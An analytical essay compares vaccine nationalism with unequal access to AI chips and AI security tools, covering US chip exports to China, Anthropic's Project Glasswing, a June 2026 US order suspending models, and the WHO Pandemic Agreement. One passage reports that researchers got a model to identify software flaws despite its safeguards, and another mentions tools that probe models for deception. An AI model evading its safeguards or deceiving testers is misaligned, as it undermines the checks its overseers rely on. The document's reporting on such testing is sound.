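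Early orders can also increase supply, as they did for vaccines. A memory-chip maker that has sold its output two years ahead can borrow to build a factory. Chip companies have less reason to fear a collapse in demand than the suppliers of bags and filters for vaccine factories did, and no law stops them from raising prices. But higher prices help the richest buyers first, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

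For countries outside the rivalry between the United States and China, competition from private buyers is probably a bigger obstacle than any export rule. American law would not usually stop an African government from building its own AI data centre, but the government would have to outbid some of the richest companies in the world for chips. The African Union faced the same obstacle when it tried to order vaccines in December 2020.

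### The chips the United States agreed to sell

Governments that treat AI as a security matter do not always keep chips at home. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US Commerce Department approved exports of more than 879,000 advanced chips to China, the United States' main rival. The figure comes from licensing records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November, which the committee describes in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, about four times as many as the department approved.

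The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to China's military. The total of nearly 900,000 is close to the maximum that Khawam thought the January rule would allow. That maximum was about twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026.

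Far fewer chips may have arrived than were approved for sale. The Chinese government told its companies to pause their orders after the United States first offered the H200, and later gave some of them conditional approval while reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences, Faisal reports. Some analysts saw Beijing's reluctance as a bargaining tactic, since Chinese AI companies badly needed the chips. Whatever its motive, the Chinese government held back some of the supply, which could not have been predicted from export controls alone.

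The White House adviser David Sacks defended the sales by arguing that the United States is safer if Chinese AI runs on American chips, because the US government then keeps some influence over it. A ban would leave China's market to its own chipmakers, such as Huawei, which would use the income to improve. American companies would lose revenue they could spend on research, and the US Treasury would lose its 25% tariff on the sales.

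Critics doubt that China would stay dependent. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that China's main weakness in AI is its inability to make enough advanced chips. If he is right, selling chips removes the weakness while Chinese factories catch up. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association gave this view some support when he told state media that the purpose of importing chips was "to catch up better". Janet Egan and James Sanders, of the Center for a New American Security, add that nobody can reliably check who uses a chip once it is inside China.

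Pottinger and the other critics seem to have the stronger argument about China, mainly because Beijing has shown that it will support its own chipmakers whether or not American chips are for sale. But both sides appeal to American security and reach opposite conclusions, which shows that a government that sees a good as strategic may have reason either to hoard it or to make others depend on it. In 2021, Russia and China sold and donated vaccines partly to gain influence, while the United States kept most of its early supply.

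The same reasoning could send chips to countries that are not rivals. The GAIN AI Act and the AI Overwatch Act would both speed up exports for trusted American companies, and FDD Action (2026), which supports the AI Overwatch Act, lists faster exports to allies among the bill's purposes. American officials worry that slow licences will push partners towards Chinese technology. A country that both powers want as an ally might therefore do quite well. Countries that neither power is trying to win over have the most to fear, and the sales to Alibaba and Tencent offer them little reassurance.

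Chipmakers' commercial interests also work against hoarding. Nvidia wants as many customers as possible and has lobbied hard to keep foreign markets open. Vaccine companies had much less reason to fight for exports in early 2021, because rich governments had already promised to buy most of the doses those companies could make.

### How chips differ from vaccines

A country needed only about two vaccine doses per person for its first campaign, and the United States became much more willing to share doses once it had enough in May 2021. Demand for chips has no such limit, because an AI company with twice as much computing power can train a larger model or serve more customers, and its competitors then want more computing power too.

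A rule that puts domestic buyers first may never allow exports if domestic demand grows as fast as supply. Suppose that factories can make 100 units of chips this year, that American buyers want 120, and that output grows by 50% a year. If American demand grows by 30% a year, it will reach 203 units in two years, when output will be 225, leaving 22 units for export. If demand also grows by 50%, American buyers will always want 20% more than the factories can make, and a rule like the GAIN AI Act's would never allow an export. A similar rule for vaccines would have stopped blocking exports within months.

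Demand for chips could still fall if investors lose patience with AI companies or better software does the same work with fewer chips. But a government could not tell its people in advance when their turn would come, as a health minister could with vaccines in 2021.

A shortage of chips is also easier to cope with than a shortage of vaccines, because a chip works for years and can serve someone on another continent, while a vaccine dose protects only one person. A hospital in Ghana can use AI without a data centre in Accra by paying for computing time in Europe or the United States. It can also use a model that someone else has trained, including an open-weight model that anyone can download. Counting the chips in a country therefore exaggerates how far behind it is, whereas the number of vaccine doses in a country in 2021 was a fairly good guide to how many people it could protect.

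The owner of rented computing power can cut off access, whereas no foreign government can take back a vaccine dose once it has been injected. Under the November 2026 rule, data centres above the threshold had only 90 days to get a licence or stop providing computing power to Chinese companies. Most other countries face no such threat today. But the American bills would make it easiest to send chips abroad when an American company keeps control of them, so more countries could come to depend on the US government's decisions. Governments that remember India's vaccine export halt may therefore want to own some chips, even if renting is cheaper.

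The losses from waiting are also harder to estimate for chips than for vaccines. Researchers could estimate how many people died because vaccines arrived after the Delta wave. A country that buys chips a year late may get better ones for the same price, and may have lost little in the meantime if it could rent computing power. But it may also have lost skilled workers and companies to places with more of it, and those losses could grow each year.

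The biggest difference between vaccines and chips is that chips also have military uses. A government that sent vaccine abroad in 2021 gave up doses that its own people could have used, but it had no reason to fear the recipients. Vaccinating them also helped the donor a little by slowing the spread of the virus. Chips that train a chatbot can also train systems for planning attacks or breaking into computer networks. The United States may therefore want China to have fewer chips even if Americans have more than they can use.

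Greater supply did much to end vaccine nationalism, but it would not remove this motive for withholding chips. More chip factories would help countries waiting behind richer buyers. They would not make Congress more willing to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China, and might make it less willing, because Nvidia could then fill every American order and still have chips to sell to Chinese companies.

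The military uses of chips also give governments a better excuse for withholding them. Keeping chips from a hostile army is much easier to defend than keeping spare vaccine from foreign nurses. The defence is weaker when officials refuse a Malaysian cloud company or a Brazilian university because the chips might end up somewhere else. In 2021 any government could see that Ghana's health workers were no threat to it. With chips, officials have to guess who the final user will be, and they can refuse a harmless buyer without ever having to show that they guessed right.

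## Who gets AI tools for safety and defence

Chip supply is limited, but most AI safety tools are software, so giving one user a copy does not leave less for others. People go without such a tool because its owner will not share it, or because they lack the staff and computing power to use it. Developers have published much of the software for testing AI models. They have kept much tighter control of the strongest models for finding security flaws, and these models can help attackers as well as defenders.

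### Tools for testing AI models

Companies and outside researchers test AI models to learn what the models can do and how they might misbehave. In 2024 the British government's AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for building and running such tests. A year later Anthropic released Petri, which uses one AI model to probe another for behaviour such as deception. A university in Nairobi can download both programs as easily as a laboratory in London.

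Many of the tests are public too. CyberGym, for example, gives a model descriptions of 1,507 past software flaws and checks whether it can write code that triggers them. But companies keep other tests private. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined the results of about fifteen security tests in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). According to the appendix, OpenAI's set of 15 simulated computer networks is internal, and so is a test run by the security company XBOW. The British institute publishes some of its results only as charts, so Epoch AI had to read the numbers off them.

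There is good reason to keep a test's answers secret. If they are public, a developer may train a model on them, even by accident, which leaves the score meaning little. But with secret answers, outsiders have to trust whoever ran the test.

Access to the models is a bigger obstacle than access to the tests. Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports "significant improvement" on multi-step simulated attacks. Most governments could only read what the institute and Anthropic chose to publish. The researchers in Nairobi can run Inspect on an open-weight model, but not on a model whose owner won't give them access.

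### Project Glasswing and those left out

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Through a programme also called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similarly capable model.

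All 11 outside partners that Anthropic named were based in the United States. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that look after the security of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

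Companies elsewhere had now heard that a model could find security flaws in their systems, but they could not use it themselves. Within ten days, the Indian payment firms Paytm, Razorpay and Pine Labs were asking for access, Bloomberg reported in *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the threat "unprecedented", and ThePrint reported that banks were told to secure their systems while officials talked to Anthropic about access.

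In Europe, finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several governments demanded access to Mythos after learning that it had found flaws in systems their banks relied on, The Next Web reported. OpenAI offered the European Commission its own security model while Anthropic was still under pressure, IAPP reported. A country that several AI companies want as a customer can use one company's offer to bargain with another, as some countries did with vaccine suppliers in 2021.

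Around the start of June, Anthropic agreed to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the best security tools. By that estimate, Glasswing had reached well under 1% of them.

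A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its conversations and passed any risky security requests they detected to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

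The government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, got the model to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said that much weaker models could find the same flaws. The administration believed Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

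American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed more than 100 approved companies and institutions to use it again (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). The government lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still working with the government on readmitting Glasswing's international partners (Anthropic, 2026, *Redeploying Fable 5*).

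ENISA waited much longer. On 1 July the European Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation had not yet led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that the agency began testing Mythos 5 in September but could not use a newer version that existed by then. The American order does not account for the whole delay. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that the two sides were already negotiating over how far into EU systems the company could see when European officials used the model.

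India's case was similar. When the order came, newspapers had just reported that India was among a select group of countries with access, according to The Wire's *Days After Reports of 'Allowing' India, US Govt Asks Anthropic to Suspend*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning against relying too much on American technology, The State of AI reported.

The order resembles the vaccine export restrictions because it divided people by nationality and Americans regained access first. But India's export halt in 2021 gave Indians hundreds of millions of doses, some of which would otherwise have gone abroad, whereas ENISA's lack of a model didn't give anyone in the United States a better one. The government could also end the restriction in a day because there was no shortage, while the countries waiting for Indian vaccine needed factories to catch up with demand.

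### The case for restricting access

Defenders and attackers often ask an AI security model for the same thing. A bank that wants to know whether a flaw matters may ask for an "exploit", a piece of code that uses the flaw to break in. If the exploit works, the flaw is real and the bank should repair it quickly. A thief could use the same code to rob the bank, so sharing these models carries a risk that sharing spare vaccine did not.

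The danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. However, Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When Mythos Preview searched curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

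In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

If Epoch AI is right, the restriction harmed defenders less than the alarm in Delhi and Brussels suggested. Razorpay could have searched its code with models that anyone could buy. It would have missed some subtle flaws and spent more time on false positives, but unlike a country with no vaccine, it had an alternative. The restriction did, however, deny attackers the ability in which Mythos was furthest ahead of other models.

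The argument for restriction weakens with time because other developers catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. An open-weight model of that strength would end the restriction for defenders and attackers alike. Glasswing therefore offered a head start, and its value depended on how many flaws people repaired before similar models became widely available.

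Anthropic has since found ways to share more without giving everyone the model. In August it let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't ask the model for an exploit, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This is a little like sending vaccine doses instead of the technology to make them. It is safer for the supplier and often enough for the customer, but the customer still depends on the supplier.

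In October Anthropic opened a programme through which security professionals could apply for three levels of access. Every level includes Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic says that new models will follow. A firm in Bangalore or Lagos, which in April had needed an invitation, could now apply, but it still had to pass a private company's checks.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies and governments rely on, and they have struggled to keep up with reports of flaws in it. Anthropic keeps a public tally of the flaws its models find in this software.

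| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Repaired, by Anthropic's count | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck counted fewer repairs, with 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Only 15 of the 217 had been added since early September, while Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws over the same period.

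The two figures measure different things. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never answered the report. The 217 include only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. About 12% of the reported flaws had a repair by Anthropic's figure, and about 4% by VulnCheck's. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, which may explain its harsh tone.

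Neither figure includes the flaws that Glasswing's partners repaired in their own products. According to a progress report from May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and businesses using an ordinary Claude model repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those businesses were mostly fixing their own code, with paid staff, whereas some volunteer maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

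Bad reports make the shortage of maintainers worse. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed, but nearly two-thirds of the reports Anthropic sent had not had that review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for every report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes how curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had not yet assessed the other nine.

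Like COVAX, Glasswing neglected delivery at first, giving far more in credits for running the model than in donations to the organisations that support maintainers. In August Anthropic added $35 million for open-source security, again in credits. The Next Web observed that credits mainly help projects that already have people to use them.

Giving more organisations a model to search the same open-source programs could do harm. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600. A maintainer who has to read the same report several times has less time for repairs. Wider access would help much more where an organisation searches its own code and has staff to act on the results.

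### Who benefits from a repair

Unlike a vaccine dose, which mainly protects the person who receives it, a repair to shared software protects everyone who installs it. The flaws on Anthropic's list include a serious one in DHIS2, a free program that health ministries in dozens of lower-income countries use to manage data. Once its developers release a repair, a ministry in Malawi can install the same one as a hospital in Norway, without access to Mythos. Mythos Preview also found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, which billions of devices use, and wolfSSL's developers have repaired that flaw.

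The strongest reason to doubt that Glasswing repeated the pattern of vaccine nationalism is that offices in Accra also benefit when Microsoft repairs Windows. By contrast, when a rich country vaccinated its healthy young adults in 2021, health workers elsewhere were no safer and often had to wait longer for their own doses.

The comparison is less reassuring for software that only one organisation uses. A payment company in India or a tax authority in Kenya may write much of its own code, and nobody at Apple or Cisco will look for flaws in it. Access to a strong model therefore matters more to these organisations, and the complaints from Indian payment firms were reasonable.

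A repair also protects a computer only once someone installs it. Anthropic warns that the repairs it counts may not be widely installed. Until they are installed, repairs can increase the danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

Suppose a hospital uses a program with a flaw that attackers don't yet know about, and there is a 1% chance each month that they will find it and break in. The program's developers then release a repair, which shows attackers where to look, and the monthly risk rises to 20% for anyone who hasn't installed it. A hospital that installs the repair within a week has about a 5% risk of a break-in and is then safe from that flaw. One that takes six months has a risk of about 74%, compared with about 6% over the same period if no repair had been released.

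These numbers are invented, and the real risk seems to have been much lower so far. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly recorded flaws to Anthropic in 2026 and knew of only two that attackers had used. Leaving flaws alone isn't safe either, because attackers will soon have models that can find them. Still, the example shows that a repair that helps a hospital with a full security team can harm one with a single overworked technician. Vaccinating people in rich countries did not make the virus more dangerous to everyone else.

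By convention, researchers wait about 45 days after a patch is released before they publish the details of a flaw, which gives slow users more time to install the patch. Anthropic does the same. But 45 days may be too short for a ministry that runs old equipment or has to send someone to each district office. Money for technicians and newer computers would probably help such users more than a place in Glasswing.

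### Who decides who comes first

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself, on the sensible principle that an hour spent on an operating system used by a billion people protects more people than an hour spent on one bank's website. However, counting the people affected favours large companies and large countries. Rwanda has about 14 million people, so an attack on all its banks could not affect 100 million, but it would still be a disaster for the country.

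The WHO's rules for sharing COVAX's vaccine had similar weaknesses, but governments could read them and argue about them. In June the US government had a list of approved organisations but did not publicly explain how it chose them. "No one knows how these companies are picked," said one critic quoted by Hiru News. Under the commerce secretary's letter, the government could change the list "at any time". According to a legal commentary in Just Security, such "one-off, private directives" leave industry and the public unable to tell what threat the government is addressing.

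The dual-use argument only partly addresses these complaints. It is a good reason to keep Mythos from anonymous customers, and some reason to admit new organisations slowly, since each one could misuse the model or let someone steal access to it. But it gives little reason to treat an EU security agency as a greater risk than an American bank. Nationality only roughly predicts who will attack whom, yet the June order used it as a test even for people who had helped to build the model.

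Anthropic and the US government also have their own interests. Anthropic gains customers and publicity from deciding who needs protection, and it has written that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. American officials have reason to protect American infrastructure first. These interests don't mean that either chose badly, but a hospital in Nairobi had no say in the choice and no one to appeal to.

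Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over this work. Such a body could also favour its most powerful members, as COVAX sometimes did. Publishing the criteria for access would be quicker than setting up a new body and would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. The application programme is a step towards this, although an approved organisation outside the United States could still suddenly lose access if the US government issued another order.

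## Arrangements for sharing vaccines and AI between countries

COVAX got most of its money late and relied on a few factories. It could not require anyone to share vaccines, and its richer members were free to buy their own. Since then, governments and international organisations have tried to fix some of these weaknesses before the next pandemic, and a few people have proposed similar schemes for AI.

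### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

WHO members approved the Pandemic Agreement on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, and formally adopted it the next day. Eleven countries abstained, including Russia, Iran, Italy, Poland and the Netherlands, and the United States did not take part, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). Some abstaining countries were worried about national sovereignty.

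The agreement centres on an exchange called the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. A country that finds a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences with laboratories and companies elsewhere. In return, countries in need would get a share of the vaccines, tests and medicines that those companies made. Indonesia wanted a similar exchange in 2007, when it withheld its bird flu samples.

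Under the text published by the WHO (2025), each participating manufacturer would sign a binding contract to give the WHO rapid access to some of its doses in a pandemic, as they left the factory. The target is 20% of production. The manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its production, and the WHO could buy the rest of its share at "affordable prices", with some flexibility for each manufacturer. The doses would go where the health risk and need were greatest, whereas COVAX at first allocated doses by population.

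Plants in Europe, India and the United States made just over 5 billion doses in 2021. By a rough estimate, the WHO's one-fifth share would have been about 1 billion, close to what COVAX delivered that year, but the doses would have arrived sooner. American plants alone had supplied 103 million doses by the end of February 2021, so the WHO's share would have been about 20 million when COVAX had only just made its first delivery.

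The other 80% would still go to whoever had ordered it, and the agreement does little to stop rich countries from ordering all of it. Its promises on buying and exporting are mostly weak.

| Problem during COVID-19 | What governments promise | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Secret contracts | To publish the terms of their purchases | "shall endeavour, as appropriate" |
| Rich countries bought only for themselves | To set aside part of their purchases for countries in difficulty | "shall consider" |
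| Unused stocks | Not to keep much more than they expect to need | "should avoid" |
| Export restrictions | To keep emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate and temporary | "recognize the importance" |
| Donated doses close to expiry | To give doses with enough shelf life and no conditions on who gets them | "shall endeavour" |
| Companies kept know-how to themselves | To promote technology transfer | "as mutually agreed" |

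A government that ordered six doses per person could keep all of these promises. It could say that it had considered setting some aside and decided against it. If another country complained, the dispute could go to arbitration only if both countries agreed, and the committee that will review countries' conduct must be "non-punitive".

The one slightly firmer duty is that every country must adopt a policy on attaching access conditions to public research money, such as affordable prices or licences for manufacturers in poorer countries. Governments could have set such conditions when they funded vaccine companies in 2020, but mostly didn't. But each country may adapt the policy to its own circumstances, so it could be very weak.

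The soft wording is defensible because the countries with vaccine factories would probably have rejected a treaty that limited how many doses they could buy, and without those countries the treaty would have no vaccine to share. The wording is also an advance on 2009, when Fidler could find no specific duty in international law to share vaccines.

The contracts with manufacturers are the strongest part of the system, but a company that has promised the WHO a fifth of its output may still be unable to get the doses out of the country. COVAX's contract with the Serum Institute was also binding, and it was no help once the Indian government stopped exports. In the United States, a priority-rated order could push the WHO's doses back in the queue.

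Negotiators could still close much of this gap. The agreement requires the detailed rules to make it easier to export vaccines, and those rules could exempt the WHO's share from any export ban. The EU made such an exemption for COVAX shipments in 2021, even though it was short of vaccine itself. India would have faced a harder choice, because its government would have had to let one dose in five leave the country while hospitals were running out of oxygen.

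### The unfinished annex

None of this is in force. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's members, adopts an annex with detailed rules for exchanging samples and products. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

The PABS annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement was due in May 2026, but negotiators could not agree, so the World Health Assembly gave them another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). Nine rounds of talks had produced no deal by mid-November. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) quoted the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes, who reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, and listed further rounds for January, February and March. Governments say they still intend to finish in time for the May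 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If a pandemic starts before the agreement takes effect, countries are only asked to follow it voluntarily.

Much of the disagreement is over when a company's obligations should begin. In December 2025 more than 80 countries, many of them African, proposed standard contracts that would make enforceable sharing a condition of any access to a pathogen from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that such rules would slow early research and burden small companies, and that some users would bypass the system. Their objection has some merit, because most early research never leads to a product. But a company has much less reason to sign once it has the sample and a promising vaccine.

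In July the two sides presented more detailed plans. The African countries want those that supply samples to keep control of the material and the raw data, and to give access through a network of national and regional institutions. The EU would keep the existing laboratories and databases, under common rules and with several kinds of access. Buder points out that the plans have much in common. Both include binding contracts and would give every sample a permanent identifier so that others could trace it. In May the Assembly also told negotiators to produce legally binding contracts, which makes a purely voluntary system less likely.

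James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, thinks both sides are relying on the wrong source of leverage. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) argues that access to samples gives poorer countries little leverage over a company, because the company can usually get the pathogen from someone else. Proving that it used a particular sample or sequence may be impractical, and restrictions on information hinder scientists. He would enforce sharing when a company asks a government to authorise its product or sells the product in that country.

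COVID-19 supports the first part of his argument. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and companies elsewhere used the genome to design vaccines. Within weeks, dozens of countries had their own samples of the virus.

Love's alternative depends on governments that may not want to use it. Companies care most about selling in rich countries, whose regulators would have to enforce the rule while their own people were waiting for the vaccine. American or European regulators would probably not hold back the first effective vaccine because its maker owed doses to Malawi. Poorer countries could set the same condition, but a company with more orders than it can fill loses little by staying out of their markets. The rule might work if rich countries wrote it into law between pandemics and punished violations with a fine instead of holding back the vaccine.

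### The United States makes its own deals

The United States completed its withdrawal from the WHO on 22 January 2026. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) attributed the decision to the WHO's handling of COVID-19 and said the government would work directly with other countries instead.

In December 2025 the United States signed health agreements with Kenya and Rwanda that included the sharing of pathogens, and up to 48 more were on the way, according to Health Policy Watch's *US-Africa Bilateral Deals Steam Ahead*. By July 2026 at least 11 countries had signed separate agreements on samples, according to the American campaign group Public Citizen. Its *Texts Show Trump’s Deals with African States Undermine WHO Equity Bargain* (2026) examined seven of them. These require the African governments to share samples and data, which the United States may pass on to drug companies,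 but none guarantees the African country any of the resulting vaccines or medicines.

The State Department is signing these agreements alongside others that restore some of the health aid the administration had cut. A health minister whose clinics have lost their funding has more use for aid this year than for a share of a vaccine that may never be needed. But each country that signs makes it easier for American companies to get samples without joining the WHO's system, which weakens the African countries' bargaining position in Geneva. Rich countries faced a similar prisoner's dilemma over vaccine purchases in 2020, but here the countries struggling to cooperate are the ones with less bargaining power.

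Zimbabwe, one of the leaders of the African group, turned down its health deal with the United States. According to Health Policy Watch's *Zambia and Zimbabwe Back Away from Prescriptive US Health Deals*, Zimbabwe's government complained that the United States had not offered to share its own data in return, and said that a separate arrangement would undermine African solidarity.

Argentina has also said it is leaving the WHO, though the legal position is unclear. The WHO's director-general advised that the withdrawal should not count as effective (Think Global Health, *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist*, 2026). In May 2026 the Assembly only "noted" it (BSS, *WHO members note Argentina's withdrawal letter*, 2026). The American absence matters much more because the United States is a major vaccine producer.

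The United States need not be entirely absent. The Pandemic Agreement is open to every state, including those outside the WHO. Negotiators have also not yet defined "participating manufacturer", so they could let American companies sign contracts with the WHO even if their government stays away. A company might sign for good publicity or early access to samples, but its government could still claim the first doses.

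### Money, factories and trade rules

Late funding was the easiest of COVAX's weaknesses to fix. COVAX had only $0.4 billion in cash at the end of 2020. Gavi's *How day zero financing could help protect the world* (2024) describes a $500 million First Response Fund, which Gavi can spend within days of an international health emergency being declared. Gavi may use it "at risk", which means paying for a vaccine that might fail.

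Part of the money left over from COVAX pays for the new fund, which Gavi has used twice. Gavi says that in 2024 it bought mpox vaccine for low-income countries within 40 days of the WHO declaring an emergency. In May 2026 it set aside $50 million for an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus. According to Gavi (2026), up to $40 million was for early access to experimental doses and later to any approved vaccine, and the rest was for the response in the affected countries.

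Both were small emergencies compared with COVID-19. At roughly $6.75 a dose, the price COVAX paid for Pfizer's vaccine, $500 million buys about 74 million doses. The United States committed 36 times as much, $18 billion, to six vaccine candidates in 2020. The fund would let Gavi place a first order early, but Gavi would need much more money within months. The Pandemic Agreement sets up a mechanism to help find emergency money from "day zero", but contributions would be voluntary.

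Building vaccine factories in more countries would reduce reliance on a few producers. The African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator offers African companies extra payments when their vaccines pass the WHO's quality checks, and again when they supply Gavi's programmes. Donors have promised it $1.2 billion, according to Gavi's *Resource Mobilisation Update* (2026). Paying for results makes sense because a factory with no orders between pandemics soon loses its trained staff. But factories that run at normal levels between pandemics would still need months to expand.

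The WHO has also tried to spread vaccine know-how by setting up an mRNA technology hub in Cape Town in 2021. There, the South African company Afrigen used public information to make its own version of Moderna's vaccine without Moderna's help. The hub teaches the method to manufacturers in other low- and middle-income countries. The pandemic ended before the hub had a vaccine to sell, which supports the view that technology transfer is a slow remedy, but some of the training will already be done when the next pandemic starts.

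The WHO, Gavi, CEPI, UNICEF and others coordinate emergency supplies through an interim medical countermeasures network. Because of the network, they should not have to set up another COVAX in the middle of a crisis, but it gives them no power over governments or companies.

Bown has proposed a trade agreement in which willing countries would accept enforceable limits on export restrictions, based on the World Trade Organization's principle of reciprocity. They would also jointly subsidise vaccine factories and their suppliers. The WTO's staff would collect details of supply chains in advance and, in a pandemic, help send scarce bags and filters to the factories that could use them best. If a vaccine failed its trial, its supplies would go to another vaccine.

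Countries have a very strong case for subsidising vaccine factories together. In an example from Bown, a pandemic costs the world $1 trillion a month and factories need 21 months to make enough vaccine for everyone. With twice the capacity, they would need only 10.5 months. If the losses shrink steadily as people get vaccinated, they total $10.5 trillion in the first case and about $5.3 trillion in the second. Doubling capacity would therefore save over $5 trillion, far more than even very expensive factories would cost.

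Reciprocity would work best among countries that supply one another, including most of the big vaccine producers. A country with no factories would gain mainly from the larger supply, and would still need a willing seller. The WHO's 20% share would therefore complement Bown's agreement, which would protect the flow of goods, by reserving some of them for people who could not pay.

### Sharing computing power

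The AI proposal closest to COVAX is in *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, a draft paper from ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute. The paper proposes an alliance modelled on Gavi that would obtain computing power for developers in poorer countries. Governments, companies and foundations would pay into it for several years at a time. As with Gavi's vaccines, countries that used the alliance would pay a larger share of the cost as their economies grew. The alliance would also set up regional hubs with computers, training and technical help.

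It could raise money early by selling "compute bonds", much as Gavi already does through the International Finance Facility for Immunisation. If a government promised $100 million a year for ten years, investors who wanted 4% interest would pay about $811 million today for the right to those payments, and the scheme could spend that money at once. COVAX could have used such an arrangement in 2020, when donors were slow to pay their pledges.

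Bonds are better suited to funding vaccines than AI chips. A child vaccinated today may be protected for decades, but a chip goes out of date in a few years, and donors would still be paying for it long afterwards. An alliance could avoid this problem by issuing shorter bonds or renting computing power as needed.

A deeper problem with the model is that the draft takes its lessons from Gavi's routine work on childhood vaccines and does not discuss COVAX. Gavi usually combines the orders of many poor countries, which gives manufacturers a large, steady market and lowers the price. This works for measles vaccine because rich countries already have all they want. When rich and poor countries wanted the same COVID-19 vaccines at the same time, combined orders could not get COVAX its doses first. AI chips are much more like COVID-19 vaccines in this respect, because the world's richest companies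 want as many as they can get.

ITS Rio cites a 2024 UN estimate that a company in a poorer country must pay $70 million for the three months of computing needed to train a large language model. An alliance with the $1.2 billion that donors have promised for African vaccine factories could pay to train about 17 such models. It would probably do more good by helping hospitals, universities and small companies use or adapt existing models.

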